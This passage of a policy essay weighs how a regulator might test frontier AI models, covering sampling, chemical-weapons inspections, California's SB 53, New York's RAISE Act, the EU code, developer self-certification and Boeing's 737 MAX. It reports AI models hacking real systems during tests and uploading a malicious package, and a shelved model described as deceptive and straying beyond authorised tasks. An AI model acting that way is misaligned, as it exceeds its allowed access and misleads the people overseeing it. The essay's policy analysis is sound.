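The custodian could also test any model that was trained with a new method or that scores far above its predecessor on programming tasks. Mythos Preview would probably have qualified, given the early signs of its strength. The custodian could usually skip testing a routine update to a model that had recently passed by a wide margin.

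*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar mixture for a different kind of inspection. Auditors would question an AI company's researchers to find out whether they understand the work AI systems did for them. The auditors could choose projects that are important or new, or that few people seem to have reviewed, but would choose some at random to track trends. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, and Bodkin and colleagues then recommend relying more on signs of risk.

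They are mainly looking for a general loss of understanding across a company, which would show up in many projects. Sampling suits that problem better than it suits a search for one dangerous model.

The random tests in a mixed scheme keep developers from learning that some kinds of model are never tested, and they help check whether the ranking works. If a model that ranked 30th turns out to be able to hack autonomously, the custodian should stop trusting its index. But at two random tests a year, such a failure could take years to find. After five years and ten tests without a dangerous result, up to about 26% of the lower-ranked models could still be dangerous.

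The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has long experience of weighted selection. In a typical year before the pandemic, it made 241 inspections of industrial and similar sites. Fewer than 30 sites in the world made the most dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists, and they received 11 of those inspections. More than 4,000 ordinary chemical plants were open to inspection, and they received 169. A site in the most dangerous group therefore had roughly a 40% chance of a visit in a given year, and an ordinary plant about 4%.

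For ordinary plants, the treaty requires random selection, weighted by factors such as geographical balance and what the organisation knows about the site. To protect the plants' owners, it allows no more than two such inspections of any ordinary plant a year. It also limits the yearly total for a country's plants in the less dangerous categories to 20, or to three plus 5% of its declared sites, whichever is lower. A country with 200 such sites would have at most 13 inspections. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a special inspection of a particular place, though none has ever done so.

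An AI custodian could copy much of this, including the cap on inspections and the published selection weights, which would make it harder for officials to use an inspection as a threat. But the OPCW knows which sites belong in its most dangerous group because their owners must declare which listed chemicals they make. The custodian would have to choose the models in its most dangerous group largely by general capability. In the invented case, the eight models it tested every year might come from three or four leading developers. The custodian would rarely inspect most other companies, but it could still delay the ones that matter most to the direction of the field.

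## Could developers or outside assessors certify models instead?

A custodian could also leave most of the testing to developers or outside assessors. Either each developer would test its own models and certify that they lack the listed capabilities, or outside assessors would do so, and the custodian would check only some of the results. Existing laws on frontier AI work roughly this way, so there is a record to judge the idea by.

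### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers dangers much like those a narrow custodian would police. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or that escape their developer's or user's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if one such incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

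Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about it on release, such as its intended uses. Most of the other duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they do if it is. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

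SB 53 sets no tests and no pass mark. A large developer must follow its own framework, so a developer that promises little can easily comply. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it does not have to let them test a particular model. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that officials have no systematic way to check compliance and have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

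The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. A developer that made an extra $500 million by hiding a dangerous capability would still be $499 million ahead after paying the maximum penalty for one violation, unless it also lost money from lawsuits or departing customers. The law also excuses a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

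New York's law uses the same thresholds and nearly the same framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and includes nothing about what its models can do, so the requirement does not amount to licensing the models. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

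New York's legislators also softened the law before it took effect. An amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. But the regulator can add reporting requirements through new rules, which is one way a modest mandate could grow.

The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice offers a way to meet them. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to test each model and report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers must usually have independent outside evaluators test the model as well. The Commission says the chapter is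 relevant only to a small number of companies.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Outside testing | Optional | Optional | Usually expected |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What officials can examine | Published documents, summaries and incident reports | The same, plus anything new rules require | Documents and the model itself |
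| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. The AI Act also lets the Commission run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw it. The European system therefore starts with developers' own tests but backs them with much stronger powers.

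### Models "similarly safe or safer"

The European code lets developers avoid testing every model in full. A developer can compare a new model with one that has already been fully assessed. If the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, creates no foreseeable new danger and has no known difference that would make it riskier, the developer can treat it as "similarly safe or safer" and does not need outside evaluators for it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents either.

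This could save a custodian a lot of work. Suppose each of the ten developers in the invented case makes one leading model and three weaker ones a year. The custodian would do 10 full assessments and 30 comparisons instead of 40 full assessments.

But all 30 comparisons would depend on the original assessments. If testers missed a hacking ability in a developer's leading model, the developer's other three, weaker models might have it too and would also pass. The benchmarks also have to measure the relevant ability. A model trained specifically to write exploits could score below the leading model on general tests and still be better at hacking. Like an inability argument, the rule offers little help with the most capable model of its time.

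### What SB 53's first year showed

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of 2025 called its approach "trust but verify", and SB 53 follows it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, explains the reasoning. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the developers' claims. Legislators can then use this evidence to write better laws.

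The attack on Hugging Face provided the most important evidence of the first year, but that evidence came from outside the law's reporting system. The attack did not count as a reportable incident, partly because of how the law defines one. An incident counts if someone is injured, if there is a catastrophe on the scale the law defines, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of such a catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody and does limited damage can meet none of these conditions. New York copied the definitions, so its 72-hour reporting deadline would probably not have applied either.

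The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt. This suits autonomous hacking better, because a break-in is evidence of the capability even if it does little damage.

The Carnegie report concludes that SB 53 is a first step. It recommends that California build up its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Little of what developers have reported is public so far. The emergency services office will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027.

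Expertise is also scarce. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An office that small could hardly repeat developers' tests, though it can read their reports.

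California may soon go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing at every stage of training and deployment. It also recommends powers to order emergency shutdowns and to limit AI that designs its own successors. Newsom accused the Trump administration of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", but California's SB 53 also lets developers write their own safety rules.

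The legislature may reject these recommendations. But they came only 14 months after Newsom signed a law that gave officials no right to test anything. As with the federal programme, the push for wider powers followed incidents. A custodian that began with self-certification should expect similar pressure after its first serious failure.

### The case for trusting developers

Developers can test a model long before anyone else. They have its parameters, its training records and every intermediate version, and their staff may have spent months learning how to get it to perform well. Outside testers with only a week may still be finding out which tools suit it. Self-certification also avoids the security risk of a government storing every company's models.

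Certification by developers is also easier to keep up to date. A developer can change its tests the week someone finds a better form of scaffolding, while a regulator may need months to amend a rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start.

Developers sometimes hold back their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised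 tasks. Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview in April.

The shelving is good evidence that a company can turn down a launch it wants, but weaker evidence for self-certification in general. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining a break-in by its own agents, so it had unusually strong reasons to be careful. It also had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready by November, so the delay set it back less than abandoning a whole line of work would have. OpenAI set the standard itself, and that standard concerned behaviour rather than a listed capability. Outsiders can't tell how many doubtful models have passed such tests at any company, because they usually hear only about the failures a company chooses to announce.

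### The case against

A developer keeps all the profit from releasing a model but may pay for only part of the harm it does. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 7.5% chance that its model can hack autonomously. Another month of tests would settle the question but cost $100 million in lost sales, and releasing a dangerous model would do $5 billion of damage. The tests would prevent an expected $375 million of damage, so they are well worth doing for society. But testing saves the developer money only if it would otherwise pay for more than about 27% of the damage. SB 53's penalties are far below that, though private lawsuits might come close.

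Even an honest developer can wrongly certify its own model. Its staff choose which tools to try, when to stop testing and whether a borderline result needs another look. A team under pressure to launch could make each of these choices in the company's favour and still believe the certificate is accurate.

Incidents during testing in 2026 also suggest that developers can miss dangers they are not looking for. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

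Other companies made similar mistakes. CNN reported one case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported another in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Including OpenAI, four leading developers had their precautions fail in much the same way within a few months.

In these incidents, the companies misjudged whether their test environments could contain the models. They were testing for hacking because they suspected their models could do it, so the incidents do not show that their capability tests were wrong. Still, a developer that overlooks an open internet connection may also overlook a better way to elicit a capability. An outside assessor who had seen the problem at one company could have looked for it at the next.

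### Boeing's 737 MAX

The best-known warning about delegated certification comes from American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its work, because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Under a programme Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected employees to approve designs on the agency's behalf. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who took part.

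The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In an early safety analysis, Boeing told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times' *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019) found that many FAA engineers did not know about the change.

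The FAA had meanwhile been handing more of the work to Boeing. It delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans at first and 79 by November 2016, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. In an internal survey that month, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work reported feeling undue pressure, a House committee found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

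In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft until they crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

Delegation was only part of the problem, because the FAA also made a terrible decision when it had good information. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair.

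Boeing's original analysis described a weaker system than the one it eventually sold. Similarly, a certificate can describe a less capable model than the one that exists after further training or better scaffolding. A custodian that relied on developers would need to learn of such changes promptly and have enough skilled staff to understand their implications.

In other ways AI developers are harder to oversee. The FAA had decades of accident reports and detailed engineering standards, and the Boeing employees who approved designs had a formal duty to the agency. A tester at an AI company normally answers only to the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers, but the RAISE Act does not.

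### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors should have less reason than developers to want a model to pass, and some now have much better access than they did at the start of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

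OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each assess the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR now works inside both companies. If confidentiality rules allow, its staff may recognise a problem at one company that they have already seen at the other. But the agreed scope of an assessment can leave out the place where the danger turns out to be, and even a short delay matters if a model is about to launch. None of these assessors can stop a release. Their influence comes from what they publish and from the embarrassment a company faces if it ignores them.

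Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them home, but AI companies invited their assessors and could presumably let the arrangements lapse. Even examiners with legal powers can become too friendly with the people they examine. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him it had taken only three weeks on the job to see this.

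It also matters who chooses and pays the assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to about half the factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

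A custodian could likewise assign assessors to developers, pay the assessors from an industry-wide fee, and repeat some of their tests. A hidden capability is harder to measure than pollution, so the improvement might be smaller. Repeating tests would catch an assessor who invented a result, but two honest assessors could still miss the same capability.

California has started to build a market for outside assessors. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a class of government-approved verifiers that developers may choose to use. A developer that uses one can cite the audit if someone later sues it, though the audit does not settle the case. Another law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and meet independence standards.

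If many customers or insurers begin to insist on such audits, the assessors could gain some of the power that critics fear a custodian would have. Credit rating agencies are a precedent. They are private companies, but US regulators have relied on their ratings since the 1930s, and a few agencies came to influence who could borrow and at what interest rate. Having several competing assessors would reduce this danger, as long as developers could not choose the most lenient one.

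### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who worries about the concentration of power, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that rules apply to a company because of its size and activities instead of the properties of a particular model. For example, the rules might apply to a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. In mid-2025, they thought five to ten American companies were at the frontier.

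A rule based on a company's spending would solve some of the problems with compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at programming and mathematics, but probably took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models also appear to fall below that limit. A spending rule would cover such models because of who made them. Regulators would also not need to decide whether an update was big enough to count as a new model. They could require the company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, and to report major decisions in between.

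Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that rules triggered by a dangerous capability give developers a reason not to look for it. A company that the rules cover either way has less to lose by finding out. Some dangers also don't come from any single model. For example, a company might let a spy steal a valuable training method, or connect two models that are each harmless alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate two objections. A company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and bankruptcy law. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, from companies too small to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest strengthening defences, and warn that strict controls on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal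 freedom.

Entity-based regulation would change the objection, because the custodian could oversee ten companies instead of examining all 40 models in the invented case. It might read, say, four reports a year from each company, but it would have a legitimate interest in everything those companies did with AI, including their security, staff and unreleased research. How much power this gave the custodian would depend on the duties the regulation imposed. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on these duties, but describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections and site licences of a nuclear power plant.

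Disclosure alone would also not give the custodian what it needs. A company's report that it has found no listed capability is useful evidence, but the company is still certifying its own model, and someone has to be able to check the report.

### Does checking certificates limit the custodian's power?

If the custodian must be able to audit any certificate, it still oversees all ten developers and all 40 models, but it can examine most of them less closely. Suppose it reads every certificate but audits only eight, choosing some at random and others because of warning signs. If each audit takes 30 days, it would have an average of 0.7 models in test at once instead of 3.3, and would need one or two teams instead of six.

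Self-certification limits the custodian's power if developers can release a model once their own tests are complete, without waiting for the audit. Delay is the custodian's strongest informal tool, and without that wait, officials cannot use it to punish a company they dislike. To stop a release, the custodian has to find a fault in the certificate and, if the law is well written, defend its decision in court.

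The limit is weaker than it looks if the custodian can choose whom to audit without giving reasons, because it could still punish a developer with a month of hostile questions. The law could require the custodian to choose by lottery or by published warning signs. The custodian would also keep some influence by deciding what a good certificate must contain. For instance, if it required an inability argument with a wide safety margin, developers would have to plan their tests around that.

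A custodian that mostly read other people's results would also know less, and it could lose the skill to judge them, as the FAA partly did with Boeing. Self-certification reduces the risk of an overseer that becomes too strong, which is the objection's concern, but it increases the risk of one that is too weak, as the FAA was in that case.

A regulator that has delegated its work can also reclaim it after a disaster, as the objection would predict. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. But in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the two alternating weeks. A regulator's role can therefore shrink once confidence returns, though in this case it took almost six years.

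Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can recall them if a later audit finds a listed capability. The custodian would have to audit their certificates before release, so it could once again make developers wait. The delays would mainly affect companies that give their models away, including some that are least able to withstand them.
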